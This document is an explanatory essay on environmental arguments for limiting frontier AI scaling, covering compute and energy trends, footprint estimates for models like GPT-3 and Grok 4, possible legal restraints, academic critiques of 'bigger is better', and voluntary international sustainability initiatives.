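# Environmental arguments for limiting the scaling of frontier AI

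## What would be limited, and what the argument must show

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and bigger models. The environmental argument for a limit is that scaling's use of electricity, water, land and materials does enough damage to justify a legal restraint. Some supporters want to restrain the models, while others want to restrain data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI and nearly every other online service run.

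### Why each new model takes more computing

Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and also the chips that supply it. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as one of three inputs that drive progress at the frontier, along with better algorithms and data. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) points out that, under the "scaling laws" researchers have fitted to past models, steady gains in accuracy take exponential growth in data, model size and training, and hence in compute. If one step up in accuracy takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand, so a developer who wants the same improvement every year has to multiply its compute every year.

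According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Better software lowers the compute needed for any given level of performance, so last year's capability gets cheaper to reproduce. But growth in model size has outweighed these savings, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and the newest models keep getting more expensive to build.

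### From calculations to carbon, water and metal

Training builds a model, and inference is running it to answer requests. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a chatbot's reply at about 100 trillion, so one training run takes as much calculation as a trillion replies. ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users, who would reach that total after about a thousand replies each. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more calculation per request. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity use. The article reports that training Grok 4, a large model xAI released in 2025, took about 0.2% of the electricity AI used that year.

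That 0.2% covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also spend compute on experiments, failed runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, used direct measurements for Olmo 3, a family of much smaller open models, and found that 82% of the compute went to development. Their figures also show that training and inference overlap. To train a model to reason, developers have it generate enormous numbers of long practice answers, which is the same work as inference. For the larger Olmo reasoning model, generating these answers used 87% of the energy in the reasoning stage of training.

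Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is that rate multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day, so it would take about 129 days to use the 310,000 MWh that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4. A 200 MW site would use the same energy in half the time. Whether a local grid can supply a site depends mostly on the power it draws, while its emissions depend on the energy it uses. Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 each year, and the energy per run has grown faster because runs have also become longer.

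Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's carbon emissions and water use from its chip-hours. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by the processor's maximum draw of 700 watts, doubled the result to account for other server equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power losses, and took three-quarters of the total because chips rarely run at full power. Multiplying that energy by the carbon intensity of gas-fired power (0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour) gave about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. For water, it multiplied the energy by separate rates for on-site cooling and the power plant, which gave a total of about 750 million liters. The estimates are highly uncertain because the chip-hours figure rests on vague public statements from xAI.

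Two identical models can have quite different footprints (the emissions, electricity, water, land and materials attributable to AI over the life of its hardware and software). The carbon emitted and water consumed per kilowatt-hour matter as much as the amount of energy used. Morrison and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in Texas, where carbon emissions from the local electricity supply were 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour. The site recirculated its cooling water and consumed none, so the only water consumed was 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour at the power plants. Each kilowatt-hour emitted about a third less carbon and consumed roughly half as much water as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4.

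Hardware adds embodied emissions, which come from making, installing and scrapping chips, servers and buildings, to the operational emissions from running them. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports the French developer's life-cycle study of its model Large 2. Training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. According to the company's breakdown, as transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison, making and disposing of servers accounted for 11% of the emissions and 5% of the water, but 61% of the depletion of metals and minerals. Clean electricity would therefore cut most of the emissions but leave most of the depletion. Mistral had to approximate the hardware figures because no reliable inventory for AI chips exists.

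### Six possible restraints

From weakest to strongest, the restraints on offer are roughly these.

1. Disclosure. Operators publish what they use. In September 2026 the European Commission approved an energy label for data centers, Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported, subject to two months' scrutiny by Parliament and Council. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's account of the July draft, describes grades from A to G for sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. One grade is for power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. The other is for liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing.

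2. Efficiency standards. Operators have to meet a minimum score. The Commission is consulting on such standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*. Both of the label's grades are ratios, so a site that doubles its servers can keep its A while using twice the electricity.

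3. Conditions on siting and power supply. A developer may build, but only away from stressed watersheds, say, or only with new renewable power to match. Conditions of this kind need not slow anything down. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would attach energy and water efficiency requirements to faster permits, with the aim of tripling European capacity in five to seven years, as Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) describes.

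4. A moratorium, meaning a temporary halt on new construction or permits that ends on a date or when stated conditions hold. OK Energy Today's *Coalition demands nationwide moratorium on data centers* (2026) covers an American coalition that wants a national one until the government sets standards on matters such as energy sourcing and grid impact.

5. A cap on data-center electricity, a standing ceiling on the total. Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement that more than 100 civil society groups signed, asks governments for "moratoria or caps on the energy demand of data centres".

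6. A cap on training compute. The law forbids any training run above a set number of calculations, wherever it takes place and however clean its power.

The order is only rough. A ten-year moratorium would restrict scaling more than a generous cap, and a compute ceiling far above anything developers plan to train would change nothing.

### Data centers and models are different targets

Only the compute cap applies directly to models. The other five limits apply to data centers, which are less closely tied to frontier models than public debate tends to assume. AI-focused data centers used about a third of all data-center electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data. The five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use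 most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A ceiling on data-center electricity would therefore restrict streaming, banking and thousands of smaller AI products as well as frontier models. A rich developer could outbid those other users for the remaining capacity and keep training larger models while total electricity use stayed flat.

Restricting the size of each site would not necessarily limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a study of how a developer could spread one 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

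A compute cap, by contrast, would stop the next tenfold jump in training but leave inference uncapped, so a company could train just below the ceiling, sell the model to another billion people and raise its electricity use every year. A cap that counted only final training runs would also miss most research compute. Mistral AI found that footprint is roughly proportional to model size for the same amount of output, so a cap that kept models small would reduce the energy used per answer, but it would not limit how many answers people ask for.

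### The argument in four premises

Whichever restraint its supporters choose, the case for a limit needs four things to be true:

1. Scaling frontier AI does serious environmental harm.
2. Milder measures will not reduce that harm enough.
3. The benefits forgone under the limit do not outweigh the harm it prevents.
4. The limit would in fact prevent the harm.

A critic has to refute only one of the argument's premises to defeat it. The premises also depend on the limit being proposed. Someone who wants a moratorium has to show that disclosure, standards and conditions would not be enough, while someone who wants a compute cap also has to show that a cap on electricity would not be enough.

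Evidence of harm starts with metered electricity, life-cycle studies, and readings of air and water near the sites. Ostrovsky cites an analysis of Memphis, Tennessee, where nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines. Attributing harm to scaling is harder. Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but the relevant figure is the part that would not be used if developers stopped building ever larger models. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, separate a model's own footprint from the consequences of using AI, which can be harmful (cheaper oil extraction) or helpful (better management of energy systems). Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, consider the effects of running AI systems the most feasible to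 analyze and those of deploying them barely understood. Most of the numbers in this debate therefore describe the footprint and don't show whether AI's net effect on the environment is good or bad.

Many campaigners judge how much harm is serious by planetary boundaries, which are scientific estimates of how far people can alter the climate, fresh water and other Earth systems before the risks become grave. *Within Bounds* demands that AI become compatible with these boundaries, and *Imposing AI* (2025), citing earlier work, says that AI affects six of the nine. The boundaries give a reason to consider total environmental impact as well as efficiency. But each boundary applies to all human activity and does not determine how the remaining room should be divided among computing, steel, farming, air travel and other uses. The claim that AI affects a boundary is also much weaker than the claim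 that it uses up a large part of it. Limiting AI because a boundary has been exceeded therefore requires a further argument about AI's share.

Whether milder measures would suffice depends on how fast chips and software will improve, how fast clean power will arrive, and how large the rebound effect will be (the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper). The energy used per AI task is falling quickly, but the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that data centers' electricity consumption will double by 2030. That forecast doesn't settle the question, which also depends on what target the measures must meet and whether the added electricity comes from clean sources or gas.

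Weighing the benefits takes economics and some ethics. The argument must compare the harm a limit would prevent with what the additional scaling would have delivered, which could include cures, profits, advertising and emissions savings elsewhere. If existing models would keep running under the limit, their benefits don't count against it. Some supporters would reject this comparison because they believe a stable climate should not be traded for convenience.

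Some supporters would refuse to weigh a stable climate against convenience at all, because they think nobody has the right to make that trade. *Within Bounds* takes a position closer to rationing. It holds that where energy is scarce, schools, hospitals and households should come before AI.

Whether a limit would work depends on how companies respond to it. The main worry is leakage, in which a restricted activity and its emissions move to a place without the restriction. Kunkel and colleagues raise this worry about carbon pricing, which digital companies could evade by moving operations to data centers in other regions. Useful evidence would include what developers did after earlier local moratoria, how easily they can rent capacity abroad, and how carbon-intensive the grids are in the places they move to.

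### Reasons that are not environmental

Campaigns rarely rely on environmental arguments alone. In Dataconomy's *Environmental groups call for national moratorium on AI data centers* (2025), the groups also cite lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, and *Within Bounds* mentions utility bills and noise. These may be good reasons to restrict data centers, but evidence for them does not support the four premises.

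Electricity bills are the concern most easily confused with environmental harm, because both begin with demand for power. A data center that runs on new solar farms could still raise its neighbors' bills if the utility spreads the cost of new lines across all customers, while one that burns gas on its own site might pollute the air without raising bills. The evidence on prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a study in which American states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices, but also a market monitor's finding that data centers contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026.

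Noise depends on the site and its distance from houses, so it supports siting rules much better than a ceiling on model scale. Job losses depend on what AI can do and how employers use it, regardless of what powers the servers. Catastrophic risk, the possibility that more capable models might cause a disaster or escape human control, doesn't depend on the power source either. People who fear it often call for a safety-based pause, a halt to training more capable models. Such a pause would cover a model trained entirely on solar power, even though most of the climate case for a limit would not apply to that model.

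## Researchers who criticize the pursuit of ever larger models

The environmental case against scaling began among AI researchers. In the late 2010s, papers on language models reported the models' accuracy but rarely the energy used to train them. The researchers who first estimated that energy use mainly wanted it published. Some later critics concluded that publishing it was not enough, but very few have called for a limit on scaling.

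### Estimating what a training run emits

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the emissions from training several leading models in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They ran each model on their own processors for up to a day and sampled the power it drew. They multiplied that power by the developers' published hardware and training time, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the energy to emissions at the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that training BERT, a Google model from 2018, emitted 1,438 pounds, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

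The best-known figure was an estimate that a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many variants of a model to find the best design, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. Google researchers had used the search to develop a translation model called the Evolved Transformer and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step used as much energy as a step in training a full-size model on eight ordinary graphics processors (GPUs).

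That assumption was wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to Google's own records, since most of them worked there and one, David So, had led the search. The search had trained its variants on a small stand-in task, and only the winning designs were scaled up. The mistake made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data center. Google's more efficient chips and buildings accounted for the rest of the 88-fold overestimate of emissions. The search had used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tons. Press reports had also presented the figure as the emissions from training a single model, although developers can reuse the result of a search many times. Google reused the result of this search in its chatbot Meena and saved 48.5 tons, fifteen times what the search had emitted.

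Training some models still took a lot of energy. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tons, almost twice the figure they had just corrected. The mistake in that earlier figure happened because outsiders had to reconstruct what Google had not published, and this lack of published data was the original complaint. Both groups asked for much the same thing. Patterson and colleagues wanted developers to measure and publish energy use and emissions, and conferences to judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy.

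Their comparison of models also complicates objections to size itself. GShard, a Google translation model with 619 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), used about 55 times less energy in training than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GShard activated only 0.25% of its parameters for each piece of text. The comparison is loose because the two models did different jobs, but a limit on parameters would have restricted the model that used less energy.

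Strubell and colleagues recommended that researchers report training time and how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters, the settings that developers tune by trial and error. They also asked industry and academia to put more effort into efficient hardware and algorithms, and governments to fund a shared computing center for academics. They did not ask for a limit on scaling, and the center would, if anything, have given researchers more computing power. But they also wrote that renewable energy is scarce, and that the energy used to train a neural network might be better used to heat a family's home. Later critics built on that remark more than on the recommendations.

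### Efficiency as a research goal

A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the complaint a formula. They used "Red AI" for research that in effect buys better results with more computing, and wrote its cost as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

where R is the result, E the cost of processing a single example, D the size of the training dataset and H the number of experiments used to tune the model. The three multiply, so doubling each one makes the result eight times as expensive. H was the factor that papers usually left out. Strubell and colleagues had gone through the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analyzing sentences, and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Training it once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide. Developing it emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

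Schwartz and colleagues also tried to show that the field paid little attention to efficiency. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75% to 90% of the papers at each conference aimed for accuracy. At the two more experimental conferences, only 10% and 20% of papers reported a new efficiency result. The gains from added computation also looked small. One image-recognition model used almost 35% more computation than its predecessor but was only half a percentage point more accurate.

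They proposed reporting the number of floating point operations (additions and multiplications) used to produce each result. They considered reporting carbon emissions but rejected it because two labs running the same experiment on different grids would publish different numbers. Electricity use had a similar drawback because it depends on the hardware. Counting operations makes sense for comparing algorithms but is less useful for judging harm, because the count is the same whether the electricity comes from coal or hydropower.

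In *Green AI*, Schwartz and colleagues described green research as "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate" and granted that expensive research had produced valuable results. They asked reviewers to give credit for efficiency but did not ask anyone to stop training large models. That moderation may help explain the paper's reach. A 2025 review with the same main title found that most writers start from Schwartz and colleagues' definition of green AI, while newer definitions have widened to cover a system's whole life cycle.

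### Who gains and who pays

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues treated the environmental impact of language models as a question of justice. They pointed out that the people harmed by climate change are mostly not the people who benefit from the models. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people in Sudan who had just been hit by floods to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They added that most language technology serves people who are already well off, such as those who can afford a smart speaker and speak a dialect it recognizes.

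"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its numbers from Strubell and colleagues, and compared their figure of 284 tons with the 5 tons that an average person emits in a year. Patterson and colleagues published a correction to that figure the following month. The correction removes the paper's most striking comparison but barely affects its argument, which concerns who bears the harm from emissions and would apply even if the emissions were smaller. The argument's weakness is that one model's emissions have no detectable effect on the Maldives, and the same reasoning would count against air travel, beef and most other things that rich countries consume. Singling out language models requires a further claim, either that they bring little benefit or that their emissions will grow very large. Both claims were plausible in 2021.

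They also recommended that researchers weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project, collect only as much data as they can document, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They wanted "research directions beyond ever larger language models", and at one point described themselves as advocating that "the field backs off from the path of ever larger LMs".

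The paper calls on researchers to stop scaling voluntarily. It gives no maximum size and proposes no law to enforce one. It also considers the objection that larger models might improve automatic captions for deaf people. It responds that there are other routes to better captions, and that if large models did prove essential, society should look for ways to keep that use while controlling the harmful ones. It leaves open whether regulation could do this. Its authors did not become allies of the safety movement, and in 2023 they criticized an open letter that called for a pause on training more powerful models.

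### The case against "bigger is better"

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) made the fullest version of the critique in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They argued that the field had mistaken scale for progress, and tested this by plotting performance against model size or training time on six kinds of task. The curves tended to flatten. A 1-gigabyte model did well at outlining organs in medical scans, and a 0.7-gigabyte model could detect objects in photographs. On spreadsheet-like data, older methods built from decision trees beat neural networks and ran much faster. Language models of similar size differed in score as much as models of different sizes did.

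They added cases where using a simpler model had not hurt performance. Researchers predicting whether surgery would stop epileptic seizures found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop. A robot that could serve dishes used a 22-megabyte vision model.

Varoquaux and colleagues focused on the energy used to run models rather than to train them. Assuming ChatGPT had 10 million daily users, they calculated that within a few weeks, answering requests would use more energy than training had. General-purpose models also used more energy per request than models built for a single task, so replacing an ordinary search engine with a chatbot increases the energy used per search. The researchers doubted that efficiency gains would solve this, citing the rebound effect.

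The evidence is strong for narrow tasks but weaker for frontier models. Only one of the six plots concerned general-purpose language models, and it used results from 2023. The paper also argued that benchmarks are poor measures of a model's usefulness. If so, a flat benchmark curve is weak evidence that usefulness has leveled off.

They claimed only that there is "too much focus on scale", not that scale is useless. Drawing on their work, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends valuing research on small systems, disclosing the computing, energy and memory used for each model, and not asking authors for experiments that need more resources than those they have already run. The last recommendation would restrain scale, but only by changing what reviewers ask for. The framework concludes that scaling should be neither the default nor always discouraged.

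*AI Scaling* (2025) held that developers had used up most of the good public text, that each addition of computing yielded smaller gains while its environmental impact rose, and that scaling up was near its practical limits. It proposed scaling "down and out" instead. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, blamed "blind belief in scaling" for both safety and environmental hazards. It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that got strong results from weaker chips after American export controls. That episode is about the closest thing to a trial of a compute limit. Scarcity seems to have pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency, but the paper also warns of a rebound effect.

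### Data, defaults and the meaning of "AI"

Most of this work counted the energy that processors use, but in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) counted the storage of training data. "Hyper-datafication" is their word for producing data on an industrial scale for AI models, including text written by other models and video recorded only for training. They collected metadata on about 550,000 datasets from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and data. The volume of data added each month had risen almost a thousandfold since March 2022, to peaks above one petabyte (a million gigabytes).

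Storing all this on Hugging Face's own servers had used about 1 GWh, equivalent to the yearly carbon footprint of some 80 people. Storing the copies that users downloaded had used more than 2 TWh, equivalent to the yearly footprint of 217,000 people. The figure for downloaded copies is over six times Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4. It assumes that one download in ten leads to three months of storage, which Wilson and colleagues regard as conservative. But they had no measurements of what users keep, and if the true share were one in a hundred, the figure would fall by nine-tenths. Datasets on a public site also give no measure of how much data frontier developers hold privately.

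The study better supports the argument about fairness. English made up 57% of the volume of the text datasets with language labels, while 18% of the world's people speak it. Wilson and colleagues also surveyed 134 people in Kenya who label and clean data. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and two-thirds of respondents had seen graphic material in their work. Cleaner electricity would not reduce these labor harms. The recommendations, called Data PROOFS, cover provenance, resource awareness, ownership, openness, frugality and standards. Frugality means giving up the belief that more data is always better. The paper suggests certificates to reward companies that disclose their impacts, but sets no limit on how much data anyone may collect.

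*Imposing AI* instead examines how companies create demand. It draws on 90 examples, collected over four months, from 53 pieces of software that had worked without generative AI and now pushed it on their users. On Snapchat, for instance, the AI assistant stayed at the top of the list of conversations and users could not remove it. The paper calls on regulators to consider rules against forced adoption. Such rules would restrict how companies push AI features, but a company could obey them while training models of any size.

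Sasha Luccioni, who co-wrote the bigger-is-better critique, returned to the subject in Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, published in November. The paper objects to treating "AI" as one thing. The programs most useful for climate science and materials research are mostly small predictive models, while the large language models behind the data-center boom have offered little of proven use there. When executives promise that AI will solve climate change, they use the reputation of the small models to justify the electricity that the large ones consume.

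Luccioni and LaCroix harshly criticize the AI build-out, especially developers who install gas turbines because the grid can't connect them quickly enough. Some of their numbers should be treated with care. They cite an estimate that turning all 13.7 billion daily Google searches into tasks for AI agents would take 200 GW, nearly half the average load of the American grid. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, enough to run a laptop for several hours, so the estimate holds only if nearly every search starts a long task.

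Even so, they propose public education, disclosure of energy use and emissions, enforcement of existing law, and new laws aimed at particular uses. They see local moratoria as an understandable reaction to strained grids and water supplies, but don't propose any themselves. They are uneasy about compute thresholds. They think the threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2023 American executive order was outdated almost at once, and they warn that such rules can protect established developers from smaller rivals.

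Of all these works, *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) comes nearest to rejecting large models altogether. It argues that a technology that uses so many resources needs an exceptionally good case for being deployed at all. Given that people use language models largely for misinformation, surveillance and stimulating desire, it argues, "it is hard to see why such systems should exist at all". The essay does not demand a ban. It calls for the public to negotiate whether the benefits outweigh the harms, preferably without the AI industry taking part. That negotiation could lead to a cap or to a decision to keep the models.

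### Has scale been worth it?

All of these critics rely to some degree on the idea that more scale brings too little benefit to justify the resources it uses. This holds up well for narrow tasks. For example, nothing since 2024 has made it sensible to use a giant language model to outline an organ in a medical scan when a small model does it just as accurately.

Luccioni and LaCroix's argument has aged badly for frontier models. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. (A mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, disputes the credit for the method.) Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. Luccioni and LaCroix,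 by contrast, cite a trial in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. A controlled trial is normally better evidence than one engineer's project, but this one tested the tools of early 2025. The essay also portrays language models as mostly instruments of misinformation and surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with how people now use them.

The critics could be right about diminishing returns and wrong about the benefit, because their curves measure accuracy, and a model's value need not follow its accuracy. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% might take many times the computing and would add less than one percentage point on a benchmark of single steps, but it would raise the model's chance of finishing the job from 37% to 90%.

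Scale doesn't account for all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the link between computing and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but stresses that this link predicts technical scores, which may not translate into economic value. OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Better training methods and heavier use of finished models have also contributed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to a century of agent time, all of it inference. Evidence that larger models bring shrinking gains reveals little about the gains from heavier use.

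Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a subtler version of the low-benefit claim in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They modeled one company scaling its computing exponentially faster than everyone else, and concluded that its lead in capability eventually shrinks to almost nothing because each extra unit of computing adds less. If that is right, a frontier training run mostly provides the same abilities sooner, and waiting would save a lot of electricity. But their model assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of text to predict the next word, and developers now also train models to reason through problems. Small models also owe part of their quality to large ones, since a standard way to make a small model, distillation, is to train it on a larger model's outputs. A limit at the frontier would therefore probably slow the small models too, though nobody in this literature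 has estimated by how much.

The cost has certainly grown. The estimates below come from different methods, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Model | Energy for training (MWh) | Emissions (metric tons) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, 2019 run | 1.5 | 0.65 | Strubell and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1,287 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 21,500 | 8,930 | Meta, cited by Wilson and colleagues |
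| Grok 4, 2025 | 310,000 | 150,000 | Epoch AI |

The energy used per training run grew about 200,000-fold in six years. The disputed 2019 estimate of 284 tons of emissions, which once symbolized the whole field's extravagance, would be about 0.2% of the emissions from training Grok 4.

None of the critics measures the benefits and environmental harm of larger models in the same unit, so a rough estimate in dollars may help. If each ton of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage (an illustrative price), Grok 4's training did $30 million of damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A carbon charge of $200 a ton would have made such a run somewhat more expensive but probably would not have stopped it. This estimate leaves out water, local air pollution and the energy used to answer requests, where Varoquaux and colleagues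 expected most of the burden to fall.

It also leaves out the question Bender and colleagues asked, which is whether the people who bear the environmental damage share in the benefits. Far more people use language models now than in 2021, so the gains are more widely spread. But a proof about fluid flow does not compensate anyone in the Maldives for a rising sea, however large the total benefit. Their argument supports compensating the people who bear the damage, or giving them a say in the decision, at least as directly as it supports a ceiling on scale.

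## Governments and companies that want sustainable AI without a ceiling

Many governments and technology companies accept that AI's environmental footprint is a problem and want developers to measure, publish and reduce it, but they don't want a ceiling on how large AI can grow. Since early 2025 they have expressed this view through a coalition, a UN resolution, two summit declarations and a climate-conference pledge, none of which is binding on companies.

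### The case for cleaner growth

A model's footprint depends heavily on the chips, buildings and power supply behind it, so companies can reduce much of the harm without anyone using less AI. A cap on electricity would restrict a solar-powered site as much as one that burns gas.

Customers can't reward the cleaner site, however, unless developers publish comparable figures. *People, Planet, Progress*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that governments first agree on standard measures of AI emissions and count data centers in their national climate plans, then set disclosure rules and efficiency benchmarks for data centers and chips. Governments would also attach environmental conditions to their own purchases. The British government's digital strategy, for example, specifies 100% renewable power for its technology operations, and suppliers must comply to win contracts.

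The essay also warns that if only a few countries require disclosure or set standards, companies may move to countries that don't, a problem known as leakage. A ceiling would presumably give companies a stronger reason to move, so supporters of cleaner growth prefer a modest agreement that nearly every country will sign.

Poorer countries have a further objection to a ceiling. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 3% of global data-center capacity, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. A worldwide ceiling near today's level would preserve that gap unless it also moved capacity from rich countries to poor ones. Cheap, efficient models that work in more languages would also partly address Bender and colleagues' complaint about who benefits, which a ceiling would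 not directly do.

All of this supports reducing the damage from each unit of AI use, but it supports unlimited growth only if that damage falls about as fast as use rises.

### A coalition without obligations

France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Early counts of its partners differ, probably because organizations were still signing up. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's launch press release, *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. In the same release, the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, cites more than 80 members, including 33 companies. IISD, a research institute that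 reports on environmental diplomacy, gives more than 100 partners and 11 countries.

Companies, associations and research institutes join the Coalition for Sustainable AI as members, while governments and international organizations join as supporters. Both groups endorse a short "Shared Vision". According to the coalition's founding document, participants take on no binding commitment and don't have to endorse the projects the coalition lists. The coalition has no legal personality and doesn't ask for money.

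The founding companies included the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the model developers Mistral AI, Cohere and Baidu, and suppliers of electricity, equipment and buildings such as EDF, Schneider Electric and Equinix. The ministry's list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, so the coalition began without most of the companies whose training runs are at issue. Many of the companies that did join sell what cleaner growth requires. They may be sincere, but a company that sells chips or electricity has little reason to want a ceiling.

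The founding document lists seven deliverables for the summit:

- a position paper on the technical challenges, from a group of 36 scientists, companies and institutions
- an International Energy Agency observatory on AI and energy
- an inventory of research, by the nonprofit Climate Change AI
- a roadmap for environmental standards, written with experts from the standards bodies ISO, IEEE and ITU
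- an inventory of ways to use AI for the environment
- a hackathon in which more than 60 teams built energy-efficient models for tasks such as spotting illegal deforestation
- a working group on using generative AI to make long environmental reports easier to consult

The standards roadmap matters most here, because nobody can compare two footprints when one includes making the chips and the other leaves it out.

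The Coalition for Sustainable AI reported about 220 members and 23 supporting countries and international organizations in a 2026 presentation. Its online hub included 25 initiatives to reduce AI's own footprint and 41 that apply AI to environmental problems. The coalition had also added a program on AI for ocean protection, promoted a competition to compress models so they use less energy, and planned a guide to public procurement for the second half of 2026.

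One project in the presentation, a life-cycle study of language models led by the company Resilio, would fill a gap. It is due by the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland and will cover up to 16 environmental indicators. At the time of the presentation, only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed it would take part. The coalition reported its progress in members, events and initiatives, but gave no figure for energy or carbon saved.

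Governments promised even less in the summit's main declaration. EU officials circulated the text beforehand as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it, participants noted that they had discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time, welcomed the new observatory and promised to share knowledge, but set no target. IISD reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed. The United States and Britain did not, though Britain supported the coalition. Singh and colleagues attribute the American refusal to worries about excessive regulation, and the British refusal to the statement's vagueness on global governance and weakness on national security.

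### One premise, two conclusions

The coalition's members signed a Shared Vision that describes AI's environmental risks in stronger terms than the coalition's work program would suggest. They expect AI's footprint "to increase exponentially" and warn that, unchecked, it could undermine climate goals, exceed planetary boundaries and "pose a limit to the deployment of AI at scale". They conclude that developers must respect the planet's ecological limits. The questions and answers attached to the founding document go further and concede that AI in its current form may harm the environment overall.

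Most of that could also appear in an argument for a cap. *Within Bounds*, which civil society groups issued for the same summit, also begins with planetary boundaries and asks for caps and moratoria.

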